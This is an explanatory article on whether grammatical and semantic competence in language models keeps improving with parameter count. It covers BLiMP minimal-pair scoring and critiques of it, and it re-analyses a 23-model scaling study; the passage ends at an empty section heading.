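# Does linguistic competence in language models keep improving with model size, or does it level off in small models?

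## What is linguistic competence in a language model, and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The model writes by picking one of those tokens, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Developers train the model to predict each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the error. A model's size is its number of parameters. A base model has had only this training. Chat assistants also go through post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

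Linguistic competence is command of a language's words, grammar and sentence meaning, as distinct from knowledge of facts. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested two English models of very different sizes. One was a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The other was Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, about 565 times as many. Llama was also trained on far more text (15 trillion tokens, compared with 40 gigabytes for GPT-2), so a difference between their scores may not be due to size.

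Researchers plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 100 million (100M) to one billion (1B) parameters is as wide as the step from 10B to 100B, although the first adds 900 million parameters and the second adds 90 billion. Researchers use this scale because a linear axis running to 70B would squeeze every model below 1B into its first seventieth.

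### Form and function

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) uses "linguistic competence" more broadly, to cover both formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of the situation and some social understanding. The narrower definition above, which leaves out facts, corresponds roughly to formal competence.

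The evidence for this split comes from neuroscience. Certain areas of the human brain respond when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. People who have lost nearly all language to brain damage can still play chess and do arithmetic. This evidence is about people, and a neural network may not separate language from these other abilities. For models, the distinction is mainly a way to sort tests.

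Formal competence covers several abilities. Lexical ability is knowledge of words. An English speaker knows what existing words mean and can tell that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not. Grammatical ability is knowledge of how words combine. Speakers of standard English say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" because the verb agrees with "dogs", even though "bedroom" is closer to it. They also know unusual constructions such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" comes before a plural. Semantic ability is the ability to work out a sentence's meaning from its words and their arrangement.

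Formal and functional competence are hard to separate when it comes to meaning. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal, and general knowledge about things and events as functional. They describe models that can tell well-formed sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" from malformed ones, yet have trouble inferring from such a sentence that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be better too. They treat this as formal success combined with functional failure. One could equally say that the inference is what the construction means, which would make the failure formal. How well a model does on "meaning" therefore depends partly on how such inferences are classified.

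Based on how they divide formal from functional abilities, Mahowald and colleagues conclude that substantial formal abilities emerge in models of about GPT-2's size and seem to plateau at a high level, while functional abilities remained patchy in the models of that time. Their evidence includes five short passages, each by a more advanced model than the last, in which the text becomes grammatical at GPT-2. One passage per model can illustrate this change, but to measure grammar, researchers need to choose the sentences themselves, because a model writing freely may never produce the constructions it would get wrong.

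### Scoring a minimal pair

The usual instrument is the minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one detail, of which one is acceptable and the other is not. "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty" form such a pair. To find the probability of a whole sentence, one feeds it to the model token by token, notes the probability the model gave to each token in view of the preceding ones, and multiplies:

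P(sentence) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token N | all earlier tokens)

The products quickly become tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The sentence with the higher log-probability counts as the model's choice. Here is the calculation for the rusty keys, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Sentence with "are" | Sentence with "is" |
|---|---|---|
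| The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| keys | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| to | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cabinet | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| are / is | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| rusty | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| full stop | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | 4.8 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Natural logarithm | −26.06 | −27.16 |

The first five tokens are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel out. The correct verb is 1.5 times as probable as the incorrect one, and "rusty" is twice as probable after the correct verb. The correct sentence is therefore three times as probable as the incorrect one, a difference of 1.10 in natural log probability. If "rusty" instead had a probability of 0.004 after "is", the incorrect sentence would be 4/3 times as probable as the correct one, even though the model still gave the correct verb a higher probability.

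To avoid this, researchers can compare only the probabilities of the two verbs after the shared beginning. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) tried both this method and whole-sentence comparison in *BLiMP*, the standard English collection of minimal pairs. The results were similar on average, though one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement when whole sentences were compared. Comparing whole sentences has remained the norm, partly because many constructions have no single word that determines which sentence is correct.

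Direct scoring repeats the comparison over many pairs and reports the percentage in which the model gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent on average, and its score on a set of 1,000 pairs would usually fall between about 47 and 53 percent. A pair counts the same whether the acceptable sentence is three times or a million times as probable as the other, so a larger model can widen this gap without changing its score.

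Sentences of different lengths need a correction, since every further token multiplies the total by a number below one. As Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, a Romanian test, point out, summed log-probability penalises longer sentences. Dividing by the number of tokens is the simplest cure. If a six-token sentence has a log-probability of −18 and an eight-token sentence −22 (invented figures again), the shorter one wins on the sum, but the longer one wins on the average, −2.75 against −3. A common refinement, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, also allows for rare words:

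SLOR = (log-probability of the sentence − sum of the log-frequencies of its tokens) ÷ number of tokens

SLOR applies the same correction for sentence length and word frequency to every model. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated the strength of the correction from human ratings, and predicted those ratings better than SLOR did. It also found that length and word frequency distort the probabilities of larger models less than those of smaller ones. A fixed correction can therefore suit the small models in a comparison better than the large ones, or the reverse.

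### How BLiMP was built

BLiMP avoids most of this by keeping the two sentences of a pair equal in length. It has 67 test types of 1,000 pairs each, each type built on a single grammatical contrast. Linguists wrote a template for each type that fixes the order of phrases in the good and the bad sentence. A program then filled the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, each labeled for features such as number, gender and the kinds of object a verb accepts.

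The test types fall into twelve groups. Some cover agreement ("These casseroles disgust Kayla" against "disgusts", or "Many girls insulted themselves" against "herself"). Others cover which phrases a verb can combine with ("Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" against "Rose wasn't boasting Mark") or words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context ("The truck has clearly tipped over" against "The truck has ever tipped over"). The group on islands covers parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against the ungrammatical "Which is John fixing bikes?"). Warstadt and colleagues checked the selection against syntax textbooks and found nearly all of it in them.

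Warstadt and colleagues also tested BLiMP on people. Twenty native speakers in the United States judged five pairs from each test type, 6,700 judgements in all, choosing the more acceptable sentence as the models do. The majority chose the intended answer in 96.4 percent of pairs, and individual judgements matched it 88.6 percent of the time. "Human level" on BLiMP can mean either figure, so a model that scores 90 percent is above one and well below the other. Warstadt and colleagues compare their models with the individual figure, which they treat as the conservative one. A GPT-2 model with 774M parameters scored 81.5 percent, while a model that had learned only which five-word sequences are common in 3.1 billion tokens of news text scored 61.2 percent.

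Templates give control over the test sentences but limit their variety. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) object that the thousand pairs in a test type essentially repeat one sentence structure with different words. In four of the six types on subject-verb agreement, the verb directly follows its subject. In the other two, a distracting noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun, so the rule "agree with the first noun" succeeds without any grasp of sentence structure. They wrote such simple rules for all 67 types, based on word positions, endings and the presence of particular words, and these averaged 84.35 percent.

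That number only somewhat weakens the case for treating a score in the eighties as proof of grammar, because the rules were written by people who knew the answers and could write a new rule for each test type. A language model isn't given the answers. The five-word model's score of 61 percent is a better guide to how much surface statistics can achieve on their own. Still, the easy items make the models look better than they are. Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2 did 22 points worse on agreement when a noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb.

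Another criticism is that templates produce sentences that make little sense, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt that the oddity always cancels out, and recommend pairs that linguists wrote by hand for journal articles and a textbook. On 2,391 such pairs, all the models they tested fell further short of human performance than on BLiMP, and a model that processed only three words at a time, scored with SLOR, did as well as a small neural network trained on speech to children.

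Models might also do well on BLiMP because most of its words are common. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 test types in versions with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. Accuracy in seven base models was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower on the very rare version than on the common one. The larger losses came where the answer depends on a fact about one word, such as that "readjust" has a passive and "flounce" normally does not. Some of that loss comes from the sentences themselves. For test types on which the models had declined, three native speakers could not decide on 32.5 percent of the very rare pairs, compared with 15.6 percent of the common ones. Overall, the results suggest that familiar vocabulary alone does not explain the models' accuracy, at least on agreement, where rare words did little harm and sometimes helped.

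### Is probability a fair measure of grammar?

A deeper objection is that probability and grammaticality are different things. Noam Chomsky illustrated this in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that people were unlikely to say but that English speakers recognise as grammatical. The linguists Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther raise the same objection to minimal-pair tests. They argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so if a model's probabilities reflected grammar, there should be a threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, without any need to compare them in pairs.

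Hu and colleagues answer with a small theory of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message m and usually puts it into words correctly, but with some small probability ε makes an error. A grammatical sentence is then about as probable as its message, and an ungrammatical one is about as probable as the message behind it times the chance of the slip:

log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

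If both sentences express the same message, subtraction removes log P(m) and leaves the drop in log probability caused by the error. If they express different messages, the difference in how probable those messages are can outweigh the effect of the error. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth mostly talk about one moon. The two sentences differ by a single letter, so even a very small edit does not guarantee that they express the same message.

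The theory predicts that no threshold will separate good sentences from bad ones when they are unpaired, and Hu and colleagues found none that did. They pooled good and bad sentences from five English collections and measured how often a randomly drawn good sentence scored higher than a randomly drawn bad one (0.5 by chance). Neither GPT-2 nor Llama-3-70B exceeded 0.75, with or without corrections for length and frequency, although both scored the good sentence higher in about 80 percent of the minimal pairs. In pairs with matched meaning, larger differences in log-probability also tended to go with larger differences in human ratings.

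This largely justifies the use of minimal pairs, but it assumes that each message has exactly one correct wording and that errors are about equally rare whatever the message. Both assumptions are plausible, but the justification is weaker if either is false. Leivada's group still has a fair point that choosing between two sentences is easier than the task people perform. This matters less when comparing model sizes, since models of every size face the same easy task.

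Direct scoring may also miss some of what a model has learned. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary sentences and spoiled a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to distinguish the originals from the spoiled copies. The classifier did better than the model's probabilities on three English tests of acceptability, but worse on tests of plausibility, where both sentences are grammatical and one describes an unlikely event. The models thus contain some information about grammar that is distinct from likelihood, though the probabilities did better on Dutch minimal pairs. Researchers also test models by asking them whether a sentence is acceptable, which is called prompted judgement, and by using collections in other languages,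 such as *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025).

### Kinds of plateau

The idea that grammar levels off in small models dates back to BLiMP. Warstadt and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, from 117M to 1,558M parameters, and all of them scored about 84 percent, give or take a point. They concluded that adding parameters was unlikely to help. Their main results give the 774M model 81.5 percent, a difference they do not explain.

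A plateau is a range of model sizes over which a score hardly rises. A curve can be flat or flatten for quite different reasons, as these invented scores show.

| Pattern (percent correct) | 100M | 1B | 10B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling effect | 90 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Floor effect | 50 | 51 | 49 | 68 |
| Diminishing returns | 60 | 75 | 82 | 85 |
| Steady gain per tenfold increase | 60 | 68 | 76 | 84 |

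A ceiling effect occurs when scores are near the highest a test allows, so models may keep improving in ways the test can't measure. On BLiMP, that maximum is probably somewhat below 100 percent, because most native speakers disagree with a few of the intended answers. Small differences near the maximum can also matter more than they seem to, since a rise from 96 to 98 percent halves the errors.

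In a floor effect, the models still score at about chance. The invented scores of 50, 51 and 49 are as flat as scores at a ceiling, but they show that the models have not learned the contrast. The jump to 68 at 100B shows why it would be rash to assume that a flat trend will continue in larger models.

With diminishing returns, each tenfold increase in size still brings a gain, but a smaller one than the last, here 15, 7 and then 3 points. Whether this counts as a plateau depends on how small a gain one is willing to ignore. The steady gain of 8 points per tenfold increase appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a flattening curve on an ordinary one, because each 8-point gain requires adding ten times as many parameters as the one before. Warstadt and colleagues found straight lines of this kind when they varied the amount of training text instead of model size. In one older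 type of network, each doubling of the text raised accuracy on "themselves" and "herself" by about 6 points, and accuracy on islands by less than half a point.

An average over many test types can hide ceilings and floors. If half the types stayed at 98 percent and the other half at 50, the average would stay at 74, which looks like neither. In a milder case, the 774M GPT-2 model scored 99.6 percent on "themselves" and "herself", where individual people scored 97.5, and 70.6 percent on islands, where they scored 84.9.

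## How do scores change across released models from 135 million to 32 billion parameters?

The most direct way to look for a plateau is to give the same tests to many released models. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) did this with 23 models ranging from 135 million to 32.8 billion parameters. They hoped to show that a compact model could handle language while outside sources supplied the facts. That plan works best if language skill stops growing at a modest size while memory for facts keeps growing, so they measured both.

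### The models and the tests

The 23 models belong to seven families: Qwen2.5 from Alibaba (six sizes), OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI (four), SmolLM2 from Hugging Face (three), Llama 3 from Meta (three), Falcon3 from the Technology Innovation Institute (three), Gemma 2 from Google (two) and Yi-1.5 from 01.AI (two). All appear to be base models, judging by their names. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are well behind the models of late 2026.

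Collado-Montañez and colleagues divided linguistic competence into lexical, grammatical and semantic ability, following the Council of Europe's framework for describing how well people know a foreign language. They tested grammatical ability with BLiMP and lexical ability with Word-in-Context (WiC), in which the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "She sat on the bank of the river" and "The bank raised its fees".

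Three tests covered sentence meaning. In Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Ben bought a car" follows from "Ana sold Ben her car", but "Ben needed a car" does not. Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MNLI) is similar but adds contradiction as a third option, so random guessing scores about 33 percent instead of 50. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), the model decides whether two questions posted on the website Quora mean the same thing.

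The overall linguistic score is an average of averages, in which BLiMP and WiC each count for a third and each of the three meaning tests counts for a ninth.

The researchers tested memorised facts with TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and three versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. They used five further tests for what they call external factual knowledge, meaning how well a model works with a text or situation supplied in the test.

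They ran every test zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, using the LM Evaluation Harness, a common software package. BLiMP uses direct scoring, while the other four language tests ask the model a question. A typical WiC prompt appears in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes an older model with 530 billion parameters. The prompt gives the two sentences and asks whether the word is used in the same way in both. The model's answer is "yes" or "no", whichever it gives the higher probability. Two thirds of the linguistic score therefore depends on handling a question format as well as on knowing English.

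### The main results

Larger models generally scored higher. Collado-Montañez and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of scores:

score = constant + slope × log(size)

The slope was 0.029 for linguistic competence and 0.059 for memorised facts. Model size accounted for about 50 percent of the variation between models in linguistic competence scores and 81 percent in scores for memorised facts.

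To turn a slope into points, one has to know which logarithm it refers to, and the researchers write only "log(Size)". Refitting the language line to their published scores gives 0.029 with natural logarithms and 0.067 with base-10 logarithms, so they must have used natural ones. A tenfold increase in size adds 2.303 to the natural logarithm, which gives:

language: 0.029 × 2.303 = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

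memorised facts: 0.059 × 2.303 = 0.136, or 13.6 percentage points

Between 1B and 10B parameters, the fitted line for language rises from about 61 to 68 percent, and the line for facts rises from about 29 to 43 percent. Each doubling of size adds about two points for language and four for facts.

The researchers also sorted the models into three groups by size and compared the groups in pairs. The small group contained the six smallest models (up to 1.54B parameters), the large group contained the six largest (from 9.24B), and the medium group contained the eleven in between. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the models by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher than the other. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

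| Groups compared | Language | Memorised facts | External facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | 0.256 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Medium and large | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.591 |
| Small and large | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

For language, only the comparison between the smallest and largest models was significant. Collado-Montañez and colleagues concluded that linguistic competence tends to stabilise at moderate sizes, with diminishing returns beyond 5 to 7 billion parameters. They also noted that Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.1 percent, close to the 71.0 percent scored by an OLMo model ten times its size. When they split the models at the median size, the gap between the larger and smaller halves was 39.5 percent for memorised facts and 18.3 percent for language. These percentages exaggerate the growth in fact scores relative to language scores because the fact scores start much lower.

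### What the average hides

The appendix gives the scores for each ability separately. Three families are enough to show how little they resemble one another.

| Model | Words (WiC) | Grammar (BLiMP) | Meaning (three tests) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 50.3 | 79.1 | 41.4 | 56.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 48.8 | 80.5 | 43.3 | 57.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50.0 | 80.2 | 45.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.4 | 81.8 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
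| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.1 | 82.5 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.5 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.9 | 83.2 | 78.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 76.9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 54.1 | 82.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 52.4 | 81.8 | 71.9 | 68.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 57.1 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 71.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4 | 81.2 | 74.3 | 71.0 |

When a separate line is fitted to each ability across all 23 models, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters is about zero for grammar, 5 points for words and 15 points for meaning. The slope of 6.7 points is the average of these three gains and does not describe any of them well.

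Sentence meaning improves by 15 points per tenfold increase in size, slightly more than the 13.6 for memorised facts, so the claim that facts grow twice as fast as language holds only because grammar and words lower the language average. The fact score is also a mix, with three quarters of it coming from TruthfulQA, which partly tests whether a model resists popular errors. TriviaQA is a purer test of recall, and its scores rise by about 27 points per tenfold increase, from 5 percent in SmolLM2-135M to 74 percent in OLMo-2-32B. Facts do seem to depend on size more than any of the three language abilities does, though the comparison is rough because a point on one test may not represent the same improvement as a point on another.

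#### Grammar

The BLiMP column is the best evidence for an early plateau. It runs from 79.1 percent at 135M to 82.9 in the largest model, and 18 of the 23 models score between 79 and just over 83. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports similar scores, with 80.0 percent for SmolLM2-135M and 81.5 for SmolLM2-1.7B. It also extends the curve, with 83.4 for Llama-3 8B and 84.2 for Llama-3 70B. That is a gain of about four points for roughly 500 times as many parameters. About a quarter of that gain is no larger than the difference between laboratories, since the paper's scores for the two SmolLM2 models are about a point higher than the Jaén group's.

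The flat average is not just a ceiling effect, because it combines test types near their ceiling with others that remain near chance. It also stays below 88.6 percent, the rate at which individual native speakers agreed with the intended answers. On a test type concerning questions that wrongly take a word out of a clause serving as the subject of a sentence, Renduchintala and Bhatia found scores of 45.4 percent for SmolLM2-135M and 49.9 percent for Llama-3 70B, both about chance. The flat average supports the claim that larger models gain little on BLiMP as a whole, but it doesn't show that small models have mastered English grammar.

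Models also reach this level early in training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an OLMo 2 model passed 80 percent on a sample of BLiMP within its first 25 billion training tokens, a tiny fraction of the text such models are trained on, and did not fall back later.

Some of the low grammar scores are hard to believe. Yi-1.5-6B scored 69.4 percent and Yi-1.5-9B 70.5, far below a SmolLM2 model with 135M parameters. Qwen2.5-3B scored 72.7, while a smaller and a larger Qwen2.5 model both scored above 82. Chance variation in the choice of sentences cannot explain these gaps, because with 67,000 pairs it would shift a score by only a few tenths of a point. Yi-1.5-6B is also unlikely to know less grammar than the much smaller SmolLM2 model, since it scored 74 percent on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. A technical problem, such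 as the way the software split or fed in the text for these models, seems more likely, but Collado-Montañez and colleagues do not discuss the dips and publish only BLiMP averages, so the cause is unknown.

Excluding the three models with dips raises the grammar slope from zero to 0.7 points per tenfold increase in model size, which is still nearly flat. The dip has a larger effect on Qwen2.5-3B's overall score. If its BLiMP score were 82, in line with the other Qwen2.5 models, its overall score would be 72, the same as the 7B model's.

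#### Words

On WiC, 15 of the 23 models score within five points of the 50 percent expected from guessing, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Their scores therefore cannot show whether vocabulary knowledge levels off in small models. The other eight score between 55 and 67 percent, and all have at least 3 billion parameters.

Even among those eight, the order is a poor measure of vocabulary. Qwen2.5 scores 62.5 percent at 3B, 58.2 at 7B, 51.9 at 14B and 67.1 at 32B, and it is implausible that knowledge of word meanings declines from 3B to 14B and then recovers. The drop at 14B still lowers the overall linguistic score from 72.4 at 7B to 71.0, although grammar and meaning both improve. From the overall scores alone, this might look like a plateau at 7B.

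Large models did poorly on WiC long before this study. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.4 percent even with worked examples in its prompt. Megatron-Turing, three times as large, scored 48.6 percent zero-shot and 58.5 percent with examples. Its parameters were the same both times, so it had some ability that the zero-shot question did not bring out. A system trained specifically for the task reached 77.9 percent, so the items themselves are not impossible. The most likely explanation for most of the scores in the column is that the zero-shot question is a poor test of what a base model knows about words.

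#### Meaning

The semantic scores seem to level off the least. Within Qwen2.5, the average rises at every step, from 55.3 percent at 0.5B to 80.7 percent at 32B. The gains shrink as the models grow: tripling the size from 0.5B to 1.5B adds almost 11 points, while the fourfold increase from 7B to 32B adds only 4. OLMo 2 follows a similar curve but stops rising at 13B.

In SmolLM2, the average rises only from 41.4 to 45.7 percent as size increases more than twelvefold. RTE rises from 49 to 60 percent and MNLI from 34 to 41, but QQP falls from 41 to 37. The average looks level partly because QQP falls and partly because the smaller models score near chance on the other two tests. The two smaller models are close to chance on MNLI, and the smallest is at chance on RTE. The first signs of improvement appear at 1.7B.

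### Low scores that may have little to do with language

On QQP, seven models score below the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at 41 percent. According to *GLUE* (2018), the test collection that includes QQP, 63 percent of the question pairs do not mean the same, so a model that always answered "same" would score about 37 percent, and one that always answered "different" about 63. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 36.9 percent and Llama-3.2-3B 37.2, almost exactly the score for always answering "same".

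This evidence is circumstantial, since the study doesn't report the models' answers, and the subset of QQP it used may have a somewhat different proportion of matching pairs. But the same models do better on other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 70 percent on RTE and 51 percent on MNLI, where guessing gives 33 percent. A model that can often tell whether one sentence follows from another should have some idea whether two questions mean the same thing. A preference for one answer would therefore explain the difference in scores better than a gap in the model's English.

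The results on MultiRC, a reading comprehension test in which the model judges candidate answers to questions about a paragraph, are even odder. Falcon3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B all scored exactly 57.20 percent, which is unlikely for models of such different sizes unless they gave the same answer throughout. Qwen2.5 fell from 39.6 percent at 0.5B to 13.8 percent at 32B. If each judgement is a choice between right and wrong, a model that scores 14 percent can distinguish the two very well, but either its labels or the scoring is reversed. MultiRC counts toward the external-facts score, not the linguistic one, but it shows how badly a zero-shot score can misrepresent a larger model's ability.

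Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain the harness, warned of this in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They tried two common prompt styles on a set of science questions. Changing the style raised Mistral-7B's score from 50 to 72 percent and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40 to 26. The best prompt differed from model to model, so the choice of prompt also affected which model came out ahead. A ranking of 23 models that uses one fixed prompt for each test therefore partly reflects how well each model suits the wording.

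Leaving out QQP changes the overall trend only slightly. The average of RTE and MNLI rises by about 14 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 15 for all three tasks. Answer bias mainly distorts the comparison between model families. It makes Llama, Gemma and SmolLM2 look much worse at sentence meaning than they probably are, and some of Qwen2.5's advantage may come from more exposure to questions in this form.

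### Does the curve flatten beyond 7 billion parameters?

The claim of diminishing returns beyond 5 to 7 billion parameters rests largely on the comparison between medium and large models, which gave p = 0.062. If the groups did not differ, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in sixteen. The result is therefore weak evidence of a difference, not evidence that there is none. With eleven models in one group and six in the other, even a substantial gain could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

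The overall linguistic scores average 61.4 percent for small models, 63.9 for medium and 70.4 for large. The gain from medium to large, where scores supposedly level off, is more than twice the gain from small to medium. A line fitted only to models below 7B rises by 3 points per tenfold increase in size, and one fitted to the eleven models from 7B upward rises by 12. The second figure is uncertain, since it falls to 8 without Qwen2.5-32B, but nothing in the pooled scores suggests that the curve flattens at 7B.

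The "not significant" result also depends on a small choice about how to average the tests, so it is weak evidence. For the group comparisons, Collado-Montañez and colleagues describe averaging the individual tests, which gives the three semantic tests three fifths of the weight. Their p-value of 0.062 matches that calculation. With their own overall score, which counts each ability as a third, the same significance test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and the difference becomes significant.

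The results for memorised facts are another reason not to infer a plateau from these p-values. Facts also show no significant difference between medium and large models, and their p-value, 0.078, is higher than the one for language. If the lack of a significant difference meant that language had stabilised, it would mean the same for memorisation of facts, which the researchers say continues to grow with size.

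These results don't show that linguistic competence improves faster above 7B, because the mix of model families also changes with size. The large group contains two Qwen2.5 models, two OLMo 2 models, one Falcon3 and one Gemma 2. It has no Llama, Yi or SmolLM2 models, most of which scored poorly. Family makes a large difference in this study: Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 62.1 percent, while Gemma-2-9B, about 19 times its size, scores 60.6. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the 0.5B model also outperformed a 2.6B Gemma model on several mathematics and coding tasks. Developers train on different texts, in different amounts and with different methods, and any of these could explain the differences between families.

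Comparing each model only with others in its family reduces the problem. Across all seven families, this lowers the slope for language from 6.7 to 5.7 points per tenfold increase in size, so most of the gain remains. Among the five families with at least three sizes, the slope ranges from 1.6 points in SmolLM2 to about 7 in Qwen2.5 and 8 in Falcon3. Above 7B, OLMo 2 gains two points by 13B and then nothing, while Qwen2.5 dips at 14B and gains almost six points by 32B. These comparisons are still imperfect because a developer may train models in the same family on different amounts of text.

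The comparison of Qwen2.5-3B with OLMo-2-32B has the same weakness. It shows that a good small model can nearly match a larger one from another developer, but Qwen2.5-3B scores almost eight points below Qwen2.5-32B.

### How competence can both improve and stabilise

Collado-Montañez and colleagues write in their abstract that linguistic competence and factual knowledge both "improve with scale", but they write in their conclusions that linguistic competence "tends to stabilize at moderate model sizes". The two statements seem to conflict, though each has some support in the same table.

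The overall score rises with model size and differs significantly between the smallest and largest models. About three quarters of that rise comes from sentence meaning and the rest from WiC, where a few of the larger models do better than chance. Grammar scores change much less, with a 135M-parameter model coming within four points of a 32.8B one. If linguistic competence meant grammar alone, the study would be good evidence for an early plateau, but its semantic tests alone would be good evidence against one, at least up to about 13B.

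The choice of axis adds to the confusion. Along the fitted line, each doubling of model size adds about two points, so each added parameter contributes less as models grow. Someone paying for the hardware may reasonably call that diminishing returns, but that is different from claiming that progress slows after 5 to 7 billion parameters. The fitted line is straight on a logarithmic axis, so it has no such turning point.

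It is debatable whether RTE, MNLI and QQP measure linguistic competence at all. Deciding that "Ben bought a car" follows from "Ana sold Ben her car" takes little more than knowing two verbs, but many items in such tests also require common sense about the world. Larger models may do better because they have more knowledge or are better at reasoning. Collado-Montañez and colleagues acknowledge that language and world knowledge are hard to separate, for instance in metaphors and cultural references, and that their tests may not fully capture how the two depend on each other. They also caution that their tests are mainly in English, and that results could differ for languages with other kinds of syntax or word formation and might not extend to other tasks, model designs or ways of scaling.

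No one appears to have published a direct replication or reply. *Separating Linguistic Competence from Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a thesis plan Collado-Montañez published in November 2025, still presents early saturation of linguistic competence as a hypothesis to test. The plan also includes a new method for measuring vocabulary, on the grounds that existing tests often work poorly across languages and specialist fields.

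*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found a clearer effect of size on grammar. Across 134 average BLiMP scores from 25 papers, larger models tended to do better, as did models with more training text. This need not contradict the flat column from Jaén. The review's scores average 72 percent, well below the 79 percent of SmolLM2-135M, so many of them come from models below the level where the 23 newer models start. Scores could rise from 65 to 80 percent among older and smaller models and hardly rise after that.

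In *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models with up to about 72 billion parameters on 1,761 minimal pairs in Quebec French. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of size, though even the best models did badly on contrasts that depend on meaning. The French pairs come from example sentences in a language guide published by the Quebec government, whereas BLiMP's come from templates. The flat curve may therefore be partly due to English or to BLiMP. Like the Jaén study, this one compares models trained on different texts, so it cannot isolate the effect of size.

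## What happens when models of different sizes are trained on the same text?

The models in a released family usually differ in more than size. Hugging Face, for example, trained SmolLM2-135M on about 2 trillion tokens and SmolLM2-1.7B on about 11 trillion. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of size therefore train their own models from scratch. They give every model the same text and keep the rest of the method as constant as they can.

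Three quantities matter in these experiments: the number of parameters, the number of distinct tokens in the training text, and the number of passes the model makes through that text (researchers call a pass an "epoch"). One pass over 500M tokens and five passes over 100M tokens both make a model process 500M tokens, but the single pass covers five times as much different text. The computing needed for training grows in proportion to all three:

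number of calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × distinct tokens × passes

If the models that used the most computing have the best grammar, then size, variety or repetition could be the reason.

Training from scratch is expensive, so most models in these experiments have at most 1.4 billion parameters. The experiments can show where scores begin to level off, but not whether they rise again at 100 billion parameters.

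### The first estimates

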